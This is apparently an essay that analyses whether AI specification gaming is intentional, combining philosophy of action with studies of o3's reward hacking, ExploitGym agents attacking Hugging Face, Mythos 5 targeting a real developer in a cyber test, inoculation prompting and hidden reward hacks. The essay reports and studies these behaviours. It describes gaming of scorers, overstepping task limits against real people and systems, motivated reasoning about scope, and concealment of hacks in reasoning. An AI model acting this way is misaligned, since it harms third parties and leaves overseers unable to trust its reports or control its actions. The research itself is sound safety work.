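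One might also object that the table describes two events rather than one, since the model writes the code and another computer runs the tests, perhaps an hour later. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on action raises a similar difficulty with an example of Davidson's. A man intentionally causes himself to trip. The tripping must occur for that description to be true, but he does not trip intentionally under any description. Davidson holds that we often describe an act by its effects, so "made the tests pass" refers to writing the code. A philosopher who counts two events would still have to ask what the model believed about the tests and the task.

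### Means, end or side effect

Now suppose the model does know that the programmer wants a function that can sort any list. It also knows that its code won't do this, but writes it anyway. Whether it intentionally fails to give her what she wants depends on whether effects that an agent foresees but doesn't seek count as intentional.

The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes a well-known pair of cases from the American philosopher Michael Bratman. Terror Bomber and Strategic Bomber both want to weaken the enemy by dropping bombs. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school so that the children's deaths will terrify the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant and knows that the bombing will kill the children too. Terror Bomber intends their deaths as a means, whereas Strategic Bomber only expects them as a side effect. Bratman regards this distinction as part of common-sense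 psychology and says we can accept it without supposing that it carries much moral weight.

We can tell an intended effect from a merely foreseen one by asking whether the action would fail without it. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* applies this test to someone who is certain that she will cause a death but doesn't intend to, "for her action will not have failed if no one dies". If somebody evacuates the children the night before, Strategic Bomber's mission can still succeed, but Terror Bomber's plan will fail.

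The same question applies to the sorting function. Suppose the programmer only ever needs those ten lists sorted. She gets everything she wanted, and the model's plan still succeeds. So when the exploit does let her down, that is a side effect, not a means or an end.

An agent can intend not to do a task, as a means to something else, without intending to let anyone down. A student who copies his homework to have a free evening gets the evening by not doing the exercises, so his plan would fail if he ended up doing them. His teacher's disappointment plays no part in getting him the evening. A model that is running out of time might skip the sorting logic for a similar reason, and it would then have intended not to do the work without intending to disappoint anyone.

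An exploit can work by fooling someone without aiming to depart from the designer's intent. If the simulated robot hand was after good ratings, it needed people to believe that it was grasping the object, but it didn't need that belief to be false, because a real grasp would have earned the same ratings. A system that hides its exploit so that nobody will undo it is different, because its plan requires the programmer not to know what it has done, though it still doesn't require her to be disappointed.

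The system would be aiming at the departure itself only if it resembled a saboteur. It would write the useless function even if an honest one were just as easy to write and earned the same reward, and it would fail at its aim if the result pleased the programmer. An experimenter could test for this by making the two options equally easy and equally rewarding. An exploit that earns more reward than honest work is no evidence of sabotage, since a system indifferent to the programmer's wishes would choose it too. Most known exploits do earn more, so "defied the programmer" is the description with the least support.

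Bratman, Gilbert Harman and Stewart Goetz would all deny that a model intends a side effect just because it foresaw the effect and went ahead. Suppose a model notes in its written reasoning that the programmer will be disappointed, weighs this against passing the tests and decides to go ahead. In *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, Rozeboom discusses two assumptions that together imply that the model intended to disappoint the programmer: that a decision covers the whole package the agent weighed up, and that we intend whatever we decide on. Bratman rejects the second assumption. Harman and Goetz reject the first, though Rozeboom thinks this means giving up the attractive idea that decisions are the conclusions of deliberation.

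In one version of Anscombe's story, the man at the pump knows about the poison but cares only about his pay and does his usual job. Anscombe says that he doesn't poison the household intentionally. Many people find this hard to accept, and the law has a term for the sense in which he does intend it. Jeremy Bentham distinguished direct from "oblique" intention, and lawyers use the latter for consequences that a person foresees as practically certain without wanting them. If the model foresaw that it would let the programmer down, then it obliquely intended to do so. Ward and colleagues designed their formal test to capture only direct intention, so Bob, who burned down his garage, doesn't count as intending to destroy Alice's car.

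### What people call intentional

Philosophers disagree about whether a side effect can ever be intentional, so Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park. Some read about a company chairman whose vice-president tells him that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of these readers, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally.

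The other readers got the same story with "help" in place of "harm". The chairman is just as indifferent, and the environment benefits. This time 77 per cent said he had *not* helped it intentionally.

Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people and a military story, in which a lieutenant wants to take a hill and doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. When his order sent them into the line of fire, 77 per cent said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 70 per cent said he had not done so intentionally. Across the two experiments, people gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise. The more praise or blame they gave, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional, with a correlation of 0.53.

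The chairman's knowledge and attitude are the same in both stories, which differ only in whether the side effect is good or bad. If people judge AI systems as they judge chairmen, which Knobe didn't test, they will probably say a model intentionally let its user down when its stored answers ruin a hospital's records, but hesitate to say so when the same code spoils a hobby project. If the shortcut also saved the user electricity, and the model knew this and didn't care, few would say it saved electricity intentionally.

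*The Knobe Effect*, a review, reports that theorists disagree about whether our concept of intentional action explains this pattern. If the concept is sensitive to moral value, people who call harmful exploits intentional are using the word correctly. If it isn't, their answers may reflect a wish to blame someone more than any view about intention. Knobe himself says that ordinary usage isn't the final authority. But it did persuade the philosopher Alfred Mele, who responded to an early version of Knobe's paper by withdrawing his claim that calling a side effect intentional is always a mistake.

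"Intentionally" is a poor word for reporting an experiment on specification gaming, because two people can agree about everything a model foresaw and planned and still disagree about whether it let the user down intentionally, if they disagree about how bad the result was. It is more informative to say which effects the model foresaw and which ones its plan depended on.

### Loopholes and the spirit of a request

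A father tells his daughter to put her tablet down. She lays it on the table and goes on watching. The psychologists Sophie Bridgers, Laura Schulz, Tomer Ullman and colleagues call this a loophole, which means doing what another person said while knowing that it isn't what that person wanted. They found that people distinguish loopholes from both compliance and refusal, and expect others to use loopholes mainly when the two sides want different things and an open refusal would have bad consequences.

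The girl couldn't do this on purpose without understanding her father. If she had thought he wanted the tablet on the table, she would have misunderstood him, not used a loophole. She has to see that his words allow two readings, know which one he meant, and pick the other because it gives her an excuse. In the terms of the table, she knows that she is exploiting a flaw in the instruction and that she isn't doing what he asked.

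Her aim, though, is to keep watching, and she uses the loophole because it lets her do so without defying him. His annoyance is a side effect she would rather avoid. Human loophole-taking therefore supports treating the departure from someone's intent as a side effect, even when the agent fully understands that intent.

Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming covers both the girl and the boat. But the boat could have found its lagoon by trial and error without understanding what anyone wanted, so comparing it to a child would assume an understanding that nobody has shown it to have. The comparison better fits a language model that recognises what its user wanted, as some current models do. Even such a model could take the shortcut for an unrelated reason. The girl chooses the literal reading partly because of how her father will react, and an experimenter would need to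 show something similar in the model before calling its behaviour a loophole in the full sense.

### Whether the word applies to AI at all

All this assumes that an AI system can intend something under at least one description. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that large language models can. Keshet distinguishes intrinsic intentionality, where a state is about something for the subject that has it, from derived intentionality, where its meaning comes from the people who interpret it. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there is none. A thermometer that wrongly displays 22°C is faulty but not mistaken, because the reading means nothing to it. In Keshet's view, a language model's output is like the thermometer's reading. It may be good or bad by our standards, but the model isn't committed to it and doesn't own it.

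Keshet's main conclusion is that models can't bear moral responsibility, but the argument also rules out intentions much more basic than cheating. If none of a model's states mean anything to it, it can't have intended anything, not even to make the tests pass, although the programmer still received useless code.

Some of the support for this is weak. Keshet points out that models pick each word partly at random, and rightly says that randomness isn't choice. But a developer can make the model always pick the most likely word, and it may well still store the ten answers, so whether it intends to pass the tests doesn't depend on the randomness. Keshet also describes training as predicting human text, with no role for the model's own sampled output. That fits the first stage of a language model's training, but in the reinforcement learning that encourages gaming, the model produces its own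 output and the rewards depend on the results.

Keshet's central claim, that the model's states have no meaning for the model itself, doesn't depend on these details. It is also very hard to test, because Keshet holds that no similarity in how a system functions would establish such meaning. Someone who accepts the claim still needs a way to distinguish a model that forgets a rule from one that breaks it as a strategy, and must do so without the word "intention".

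In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that quick dismissals of this kind fail. One common dismissal is that a model can't really have an ability if it fails on slight variations of a task. They reply that such failures often have other causes. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks rather than letter by letter. People make comparable mistakes, such as answering "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah built it.

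Another objection to mental explanations is that a model only multiplies matrices or predicts the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this rules out a mental explanation only if the two explanations compete and the mechanical one is better. We don't usually think an account of someone's neurons shows that she had no reasons. The mechanical explanation also fits any output. "It multiplied matrices" is as true of a model that stores ten answers as of one that writes a proper sorting function. "It wanted the tests to pass" at least predicts that the model will change its code if the programmer adds an eleventh test that the code fails.

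They defend what they call modest inflationism, the view that we may credit language models with beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense. In this sense, a belief is an internal state that has content and plays the causal role we normally expect of beliefs. They urge more caution about consciousness, rational deliberation and moral agency. In the case of the sorting function, their view would let us say that the model intended to make the tests pass and, if it had the right beliefs about the programmer, that it knew it was exploiting a flaw. "Cheated" is harder to justify as a moral accusation, since that seems to require a moral agent.

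Modest inflationism justifies looking for such states in a model, but doesn't show that any particular model has them. Part of the case for it is that people readily treat chatbots as having minds, and Grzankowski and colleagues admit that people can be wrong about this, as when a very simple chatbot such as ELIZA fools someone. Having beliefs and desires may also not be enough for having intentions. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman rejects reducing intentions to desires and beliefs, because people are planning creatures who settle in advance on what they will do. A coding agent that writes a plan and keeps to it over many steps looks more like such a creature than the boat does.

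Many AI researchers prefer to avoid the dispute. Ward and colleagues cite a study of manipulation that describes a system as acting "as if" it were pursuing an incentive, and a study of lying by language models that defines a lie without mentioning intent. Whether or not Keshet is right, an experimenter can use Ward and colleagues' own behavioural test to say that the model intended the tests to pass.

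But the problem of descriptions arises here too. Ward and colleagues apply their definition to the nephew who unknowingly runs over his uncle, and get the right verdict by drawing the causal diagram from the nephew's point of view, with the uncle and the pedestrian as separate items. To do the same for the coding model, someone has to decide whether the model's own picture includes "the programmer gets a function that can sort" separately from "the tests pass". If it does, the model foresaw that it was letting her down and carried on; otherwise it never registered this, and the ten passing tests would look the same either way.

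## Systems that know what was wanted

We can ask a language model what its programmer wanted, but nobody could ask the program that steered the boat in CoastRunners. METR drew attention to this difference in June 2025. The CoastRunners program had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for or how people expected it to play, so it could not have known that it was gaming anything. Recent language models can describe which behaviour their designers would object to and why, and they say they would never behave that way, but some of them then do.

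We can't expect a program to respect the spirit of a race if it doesn't know what a race is. But if a model knows that its programmer wants a working sorting function and stores ten answers instead of writing one, ignorance no longer explains the exploit, and harsher descriptions such as cheating become easier to defend. A model that understands a request might also adopt it as its own goal, in which case the exploit would depart from the model's intention as well as the programmer's.

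### What o3 said about its plans

In one task, METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast version of a numerical program. o3 wrote a program that copied the scoring software's own answer and hid how long it took. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

These ten answers were all about one plan, so they show that o3's verdict on that plan was stable, but not how often it recognises its exploits. The question may also have hinted at the answer, since people seldom ask whether a plan adheres to the user's intention unless they suspect that it doesn't. But on some other tasks o3 reliably answered that its exploit *was* in line with what users intended, so it wasn't simply giving the answer the question implied. Those answers also suggest that a model can know in general what designers want and still misjudge what they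 want on a particular task.

METR also tried making the user's wishes clear in advance. It added different instructions to the prompt of an AI research task, ran o3 20 times with each, and counted the runs in which o3's first output described a plan to game the task. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to game the task in most runs. It also did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that would have real-world consequences.

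Twenty runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. If an instruction cut the true rate from 80 per cent to 60, we would expect a difference of only four runs, which chance could easily hide. METR also concedes that o3 would probably notice that the story about the scientists was contrived, so o3 might act differently if it believed the stakes were real. Still, someone who had merely overlooked that cheating was unwelcome would stop when told, and o3 mostly didn't.

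Unclear prompts probably didn't cause the gaming. METR had tested its tasks on people to make sure the instructions were clear, and it paid human testers more for better scores. It knows of only one who gamed a task the way models do. This comparison makes the humans look slightly more honest than they were, because they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which a few of them used. But people evidently didn't take the instructions to mean that they should fool the scoring software.

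### Knowing at the time

An answer given afterwards is often poor evidence of what someone had in mind during the act. The professor who insulted his student without realising it may see that he was rude if a colleague asks him later. He knew enough to work it out, but he may not have thought about it while he was speaking. When METR questioned o3, the request and the plan were both in its context, and METR asked it to compare them. It had not been asked to do so while it was writing the program.

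What a model writes as it acts is better evidence. In the code for another exploit, o3 left a comment explaining, without being asked, that its trick would make the checking software "believe every element matches". METR also built a detector for reasoning about exploits, and OpenAI ran it on o3's private reasoning from 2,752 of METR's earlier queries. METR read the 15 cases the detector rated most suspicious and 10 picked at random from the rest. The private reasoning closely matched the reasoning o3 had given in its output.

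So o3 sometimes knew at the time that it was fooling a piece of software. It is less clear whether it was also thinking about the user, because a model can know that a trick will get past a test without considering whether anyone would object.

### Agents that expected a check on the route

In July 2026, a belief about what the designers wanted shaped the behaviour of hundreds of AI agents for days. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a target program and retrieve a "flag", a string of characters that serves as proof of success. Their instructions were to use one specified weakness in the target, with a warning that they would fail if they used any other approach. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform that had no part in the task.

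Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce correct flags using a method the instructions ruled out. They could have submitted these for full marks, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents had read the research paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a scorer would check the record of their work to see whether the flag came from the specified weakness. They called this imagined scorer "causal".

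Davidson drew the same distinction between getting the right result and getting it in the right way. An agent that didn't know about the intended route would have submitted its flag and stopped. These agents went on to look for a way to satisfy a check that didn't exist. Their behaviour makes little sense unless they knew which route OpenAI wanted, so we don't need to ask them afterwards whether they did.

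This shows only what they believed about the scorer. An agent could treat "use this weakness" as a marking rule, like a word limit in an essay, without thinking about the people who set the task. Some of the written reasoning is more explicit about what was wanted. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," referring to Hugging Face's systems. Another noted that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues had between 10 and 30 records searched for this kind of awareness, and found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

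They also looked at why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 hoped to find a solution or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. (An agent could have several motives.) For around 60, the main aim was to understand the scorer or get its code. The motives listed did not include a wish to defy OpenAI or harm Hugging Face. Most of the agents wanted a pass, and on a task they believed to be impossible, they could get one only by fooling the scorer about how they had done it, but letting OpenAI down did not serve that goal.

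The quotations are more trustworthy than the counts, because GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did the sorting and the investigators had little time to check its work. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Knowing that something was off limits occasionally stopped an agent. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the others for their consent. Another objected that this would be manipulating a real person outside the test, and the first dropped the idea. These agents could act on a judgement about limits, but such judgements seldom kept them from taking part in the attack.

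### The same model, working and questioned

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident in its own testing that month. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had asked Claude Mythos 5, which had access to the real internet, to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

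The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, an iTnews report, quotes reasoning in which the model judged GitHub, which hosted the project, to be "genuinely real". The model apparently still took the developers to be part of the test.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested what the model knew without the delay in METR's question. During long tasks, a model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and started two kinds of run from it, so both began with the same information. In one, the model carried on with its task in a simulation without internet access. In the other, the researchers asked it about the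 maintainer and the limits of the task.

The researchers then added up to 16 details to the summary that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued with the attack in all 25 runs.

Mythos 5 may not have known that its target was real when it attacked. It judged the target to be real in one run and carried on with the attack in a separate run, where it may never have made that judgement. Across the models tested, the written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which a model attacked. In the remaining runs, the models may not have been thinking about whether the target was real, even if they could have answered correctly when asked.

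When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often reasoned badly. It argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. It also argued in a circle that the exercise must have a solution and every other way in was blocked, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of invalid argument from the answers of several models, and every type favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task, though they say their evidence for that cause is indirect.

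They also let the runs with all 16 additions continue and asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The further it got in the task, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated, although it had seen nothing to support this. The answer therefore depends on when the model is asked. An early answer may express a judgement that the model won't use, and the task may have distorted a later one. This makes o3's ten answers a little more impressive, because o3 still said "no" when it already had a plan to defend at the time METR asked.

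The result also depends on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Mentioning harm in the question may cause some of the caution in the models' answers.

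In a further trial, the researchers kept all 16 additions and included a section in the summary that told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 now attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues are understandably worried about those three, but the other 22 are just as informative. Sixteen details about the maintainer had not stopped the attack once, and a plain prohibition nearly always did. If the model had already been treating the attack as out of scope while it worked, the prohibition would have told it nothing new. The drop suggests that in most runs this judgement was not guiding the model until the prohibition supplied it. (People do sometimes obey a sign that tells them only what they already know, so the inference isn't certain.)

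Instructions had far less effect on o3. One possible reason is that METR told o3 not to cheat, which left it to decide whether its plan counted as cheating, whereas AISI explicitly prohibited what Mythos 5 was about to do.

If Mythos 5 did believe the maintainer was a simulation, it didn't intentionally attack a real person, just as Hamlet didn't intentionally kill Polonius. But Hamlet made an honest mistake, whereas Mythos 5 seems to have reached its belief partly because the belief let it continue. In an assessment of some similar incidents, Anthropic describes two faults in its models: "biased reasoning", a tendency to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they are on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A reckless agent can attack someone without ever settling whether that person exists, in which case it neither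 knows the person is real nor is innocently unaware of it.

### When the request becomes the model's own goal

A critic can use the evidence that models understand requests to attack the claim that gaming departs from the designer's intent and not the agent's. Unlike the boat, a language model receives its task in words and may take it on as a helpful colleague would. It reads "write a function that sorts any list" and sets out to write one, but delivers ten stored answers. The result then departs from the model's intent as well as the programmer's. If the critic is right, the contrast between the climber and the boat doesn't carry over to the systems that most people now use.

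The critic's starting point is plausible, because models usually do what people ask. On one large set of METR's tasks, o3 gamed only 0.7 per cent of runs, although METR may have missed some. On another set, it gamed around 30 per cent. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the second set, or because those tasks were harder. Both results came from the same model, so we can't explain its exploits by saying that o3 never tries to do what people ask. OpenAI's hacking agents also spent much of their early communication trying to find valid solutions.

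The key question is what happened to the request after the model read it and before it produced the exploit. The table gives four possibilities for the sorting function.

| What became of the request | How the model came to store ten answers | What went wrong from the model's side |
|---|---|---|
| The model never adopted it | It aimed only to pass the tests from the start | Nothing |
| The model dropped it | It tried to write a real sorting function, gave up and settled for a pass | It abandoned one goal and achieved another |
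| The model acted against it | It still judged that it should write a real one, but took the shortcut | It went against its own judgement |
| The model misread it | It thought that the ten tests were the whole job | It failed to do what the programmer asked, without noticing |

If the model never adopted the request, the critic's objection doesn't apply. Some of METR's results fit this possibility, since o3 often described a plan to game the task in its first output, when it had had little opportunity to adopt the request and then abandon it. METR gave o3 no reward for its scores, so if o3 was aiming at a high score, it got that aim from its training or from the prompt.

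The ExploitGym agents look more like systems that dropped the request. One studied the weakness it was supposed to use and concluded that the weakness could not possibly lead to the flag. It may well have been right, because an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's targets can't be broken into by the intended route. Many philosophers hold that people can't intend to do what they are sure they can't do. If so, the agent could no longer intend to do the task as OpenAI had set it. It could have reported that the task was impossible, but it kept the aim of passing and looked for another way. Keil's driver also finds another way when a road to the airport is closed, but unlike the agent, she had not been told which route to take.

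Some agents later gave up even the aim of passing. They risked or sacrificed their own attempts so they could gather information for the others, usually after other agents had asked them to. One reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. A model that readily adopts requests may therefore follow someone else's request instead of the user's.

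Philosophers call it weakness of will when someone acts against a goal they still accept, as when a man who has resolved to give up smoking, and still thinks he should, lights a cigarette. Davidson counted such acts as intentional. The smoker doesn't light the cigarette by accident. Clear examples are hard to find among the models. The agent that called the attack out of scope went on to write "We *should* continue", so it had weighed the limit against other considerations and decided to override it. Mythos 5 would be a better example if it judged the attack wrong at the moment it continued, but the experiments don't establish that it did.

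o3 may have misread the request on the tasks where it reliably said that its exploit fitted the user's intentions. METR suggests that models might see some tasks as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge, especially in cybersecurity, where the task itself calls for hacking. A model in this position resembles a shopper who misreads his wife's handwriting. He buys the margarine intentionally but fails to bring home what she asked for. But a model that says its exploit was acceptable may have reached that view because it was convenient, as Mythos 5 seems to have done, so its answer alone doesn't prove an honest misreading.

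### A failure, not a fluke

The critic is right that a model can depart from its own intention, but that doesn't make its exploit a deviant causal chain. In a deviant causal chain, the intended result comes about, but by a fluke. Gaming by definition misses the result the designer intended, so if the model intended the same result, it didn't achieve what it intended either.

When the model adopts the programmer's request as its own aim, its exploit fails by its own standard as well as the programmer's. The climber, by contrast, got what he wanted. The claim that gaming systems succeed at their own objective is too simple for a model with two aims. The model may have aimed both to pass the tests and to give the programmer a working function, in which case storing answers achieves the first aim but sacrifices the second.

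The argument doesn't cover a model that takes on only part of a request. Suppose a programmer asks for a faster version of a program that gives the same results, but tests only the speed. The model aims only to get the running time below one second. It works out a sound way to do this, but makes a typing error that switches off half of the calculation, and the program finishes in half a second with the wrong results. The program passes the speed test, but it isn't what the programmer wanted. The model has reached its own narrower aim through a slip, so this is a deviant chain, unless the model would have accepted that route. Gaming and agent-level deviance can therefore occur together. But o3 and the ExploitGym agents often described their exploits before carrying them out, so in those cases the exploits were not slips.

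To find out why a model didn't do what was requested, an experimenter could give it an impossible task, wait until it turns to an exploit, then repair the task and tell the model it can now be done. A model that had dropped the request only because it was impossible should return to honest work, but one that never adopted the request has no reason to, since the exploit already earns a pass. If the model keeps using the exploit, the experimenter could explain what the programmer wants. A model that had misread the request should then change course, while one that was acting against its own judgement would learn nothing from the explanation.

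## What changes when the designer permits the exploit

If the programmer needs only ten lists sorted, a function that stores ten answers gives her what she wanted, and the model that wrote it hasn't gamed anything. The code is the same as when she wanted a function for any list. In this respect gaming is like being an uncle, since a man becomes an uncle when his sister has a child, even if nothing about him changes.

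If gaming is a relation to the designer's intent, changing the intent should remove the gaming even though the behaviour stays the same. Researchers have come close to testing this by permitting or requesting exploits in a model's prompt. But the model reads the prompt, so these experiments change its input as well as what the designer asks for. They can show whether permission affects the model, but they can't isolate the effect of intent on whether behaviour counts as gaming, which follows from the definition anyway.

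### Exploits that nobody permitted

As a baseline, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, examined OpenAI models that had learned exploits without permission. One, from the o3-mini family, was trained with a grader that didn't notice when the model altered the tests. By the end of reinforcement learning, this model hacked the tests around 80 per cent of the time, while a copy with a stricter grader almost never tried. Another, GPT-4o, was trained to imitate 6,000 answers that changed, skipped or hard-coded their tests.

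Training a model on bad advice or insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Training on exploits had a milder effect. All these models scored 0 per cent on the main test, which measures malice and encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. But the ones that had learned to hack were more likely than their controls to answer confidently when the answer required tools they didn't have, and to remove safety checks to make a program more efficient. A narrow habit of altering tests wouldn't explain why a model answers as if it had used a tool it doesn't have.

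### Asking for the exploit in training

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to stop models from learning an exploit by asking for it. The method has four steps:

1. Collect coding problems, each with an answer that simply returns the value its test expects.
2. Add a sentence to each problem that asks for code that passes the given test and fails on other inputs.
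3. Train the model to imitate the answers, which stay as they were.
4. Remove the added sentence when testing the model.

The training answers are the same with and without the added sentence, so the behaviour stays fixed while the request changes. After the ordinary prompt, such an answer is an exploit. After the altered prompt, it is what the user asked for. (The researchers don't want this code themselves. As with Palisade's chess prompt, the wish belongs to an imaginary user.)

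The researchers tried this on Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, and checked its programs against one test it could see and two it couldn't. Trained with the request, the model hacked less and solved more problems than when trained on the same answers without it. With two of the four requests, it solved more problems than before training, although every training answer was a hack. The researchers think it still learned to write valid Python and follow instructions.

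Leaving the training unchanged and asking for a general solution only at test time worked less well than any of the four requests. Adding irrelevant sentences in training, such as an instruction to avoid the language C#, also did much worse than the requests, so the content of the added sentence matters.

The other three tasks gave similar but less even results:

- **Restaurant reviews.** In training, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores, and in the test they had low ones. The best prompt, which described this pattern, recovered most of the accuracy that a model loses by relying on it. A prompt that named a different feature did much worse.
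- **Arithmetic.** The user was always right in training, so the model learned to agree with users. Telling it to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this, but "respond as if" worked far less well. A later paper, *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, found that inoculated models rarely go on to correct the user's mistake.
- **Online arguments.** A model learned from replies on Reddit that were both persuasive and abusive. Four of the five requests for abuse made it less abusive afterwards than a test-time instruction to be nice did.

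Wichers and colleagues attribute the effect to training having less to teach when the prompt asks for the hack. Suppose a model would write a particular hack 1 per cent of the time after an ordinary prompt and 50 per cent of the time when asked. To make the model always write it, training must multiply the hack's probability by 100 with the ordinary prompt but only by 2 with the request. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls this "explaining away", because the prompt already accounts for most of the behaviour.

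They also offer a rough formula:

T_after = T_before + k(T* − T_asked)

T_before and T_after are how often the model hacks under the ordinary prompt, before and after training. T_asked is how often the untrained model hacks when the prompt requests it, and T* is the rate that the training data rewards. The factor k measures how much of a change learned with the request in the prompt carries over to the ordinary prompt.

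Suppose T* is 90 per cent, and the untrained model hacks 5 per cent of the time normally and 60 per cent when asked. If k is 1, training with the request adds 30 points, so the model ends up hacking 35 per cent of the time normally, compared with 90 per cent if it had been trained without the request. If the request alone had raised the rate to 90 per cent, training would have added nothing.

The formula implies that the prompts that best elicit a behaviour should also protect best against learning it. In four of the five cases the researchers checked, the correlation between elicitation and protection was between 0.57 and 0.90. The exception was Qwen 2, which did not hack when prompted to before training. The prompts still protected it, so elicitation can't be the whole explanation.

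The formula doesn't refer to permission, so any prompt that produces the behaviour should work, including one that permits nothing. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." This greatly reduced emergent misalignment from datasets of insecure code, reward hacks, and odd tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. A placebo prompt that resembled a working one but didn't mention errors in the code gave no protection.

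These experiments used imitation, whereas most gaming arises in reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues report that Ariana Azarbal and others tried similar prompts in reinforcement learning and found that they can reduce specification gaming. According to the title of Azarbal's paper, this didn't require changing the specification. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and others found that inoculation cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 per cent in production training.

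### From "please hack" to "hacking is misaligned"

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used reinforcement learning to train four open models on hard programming problems. Every prompt described the same three ways to fool the testing software, one of which is to end the program before any test can fail. Only the next few lines differed:

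- "Please hack" said that hacking would help the developers find weaknesses and counted as aligned behaviour.
- "Hacking is okay" said that the only goal was to make the grading script pass.
- The neutral version added nothing.
- "Don't hack" called the tricks undesirable and told the model to solve problems normally.
- "Hacking is misaligned" added that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them.

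Under all five prompts, hacks came to make up almost all the programs that passed, and the pass rate on a stricter check stayed near zero. The two prompts that prohibited hacking delayed it and modestly reduced it, but didn't prevent it. Similarly, METR's instructions not to cheat had little effect on o3. Writing a program that shuts down the tests therefore complies with the first prompt and disobeys the fourth, although the code and the reward are the same.

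The models' written reasoning changed much more. The table gives the percentage of confirmed hacks that were openly acknowledged in the reasoning, as judged by another model. In the remaining cases, the hack was either missing from the reasoning or presented there as legitimate.

| Prompt | Qwen 14B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please hack | 98 | 99 | 91 | 99 |
| Hacking is okay | 99 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
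| Neutral | 2 | 98 | 20 | 100 |
| Don't hack | 1 | 0 | 4 | 89 |
| Hacking is misaligned | 1 | 2 | 59 | 90 |

Forbidding an exploit is neither necessary for concealment nor enough to cause it. The larger Qwen model did not disclose its hacking even under the neutral prompt, and Gemma usually disclosed the exploit it had been told not to use. The smaller Qwen model's disclosure rate, however, fell from 98 per cent to almost nothing once the prompt forbade hacking.

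The prohibition in the strictest prompt changed how the smaller Qwen model described its exploit more than whether it used one. After training under that prompt, the model could still identify the tricks as hacks in multiple-choice questions. But when Hu and colleagues asked about its own use of a trick, it tended to describe the trick as a way to *prevent* hacking.

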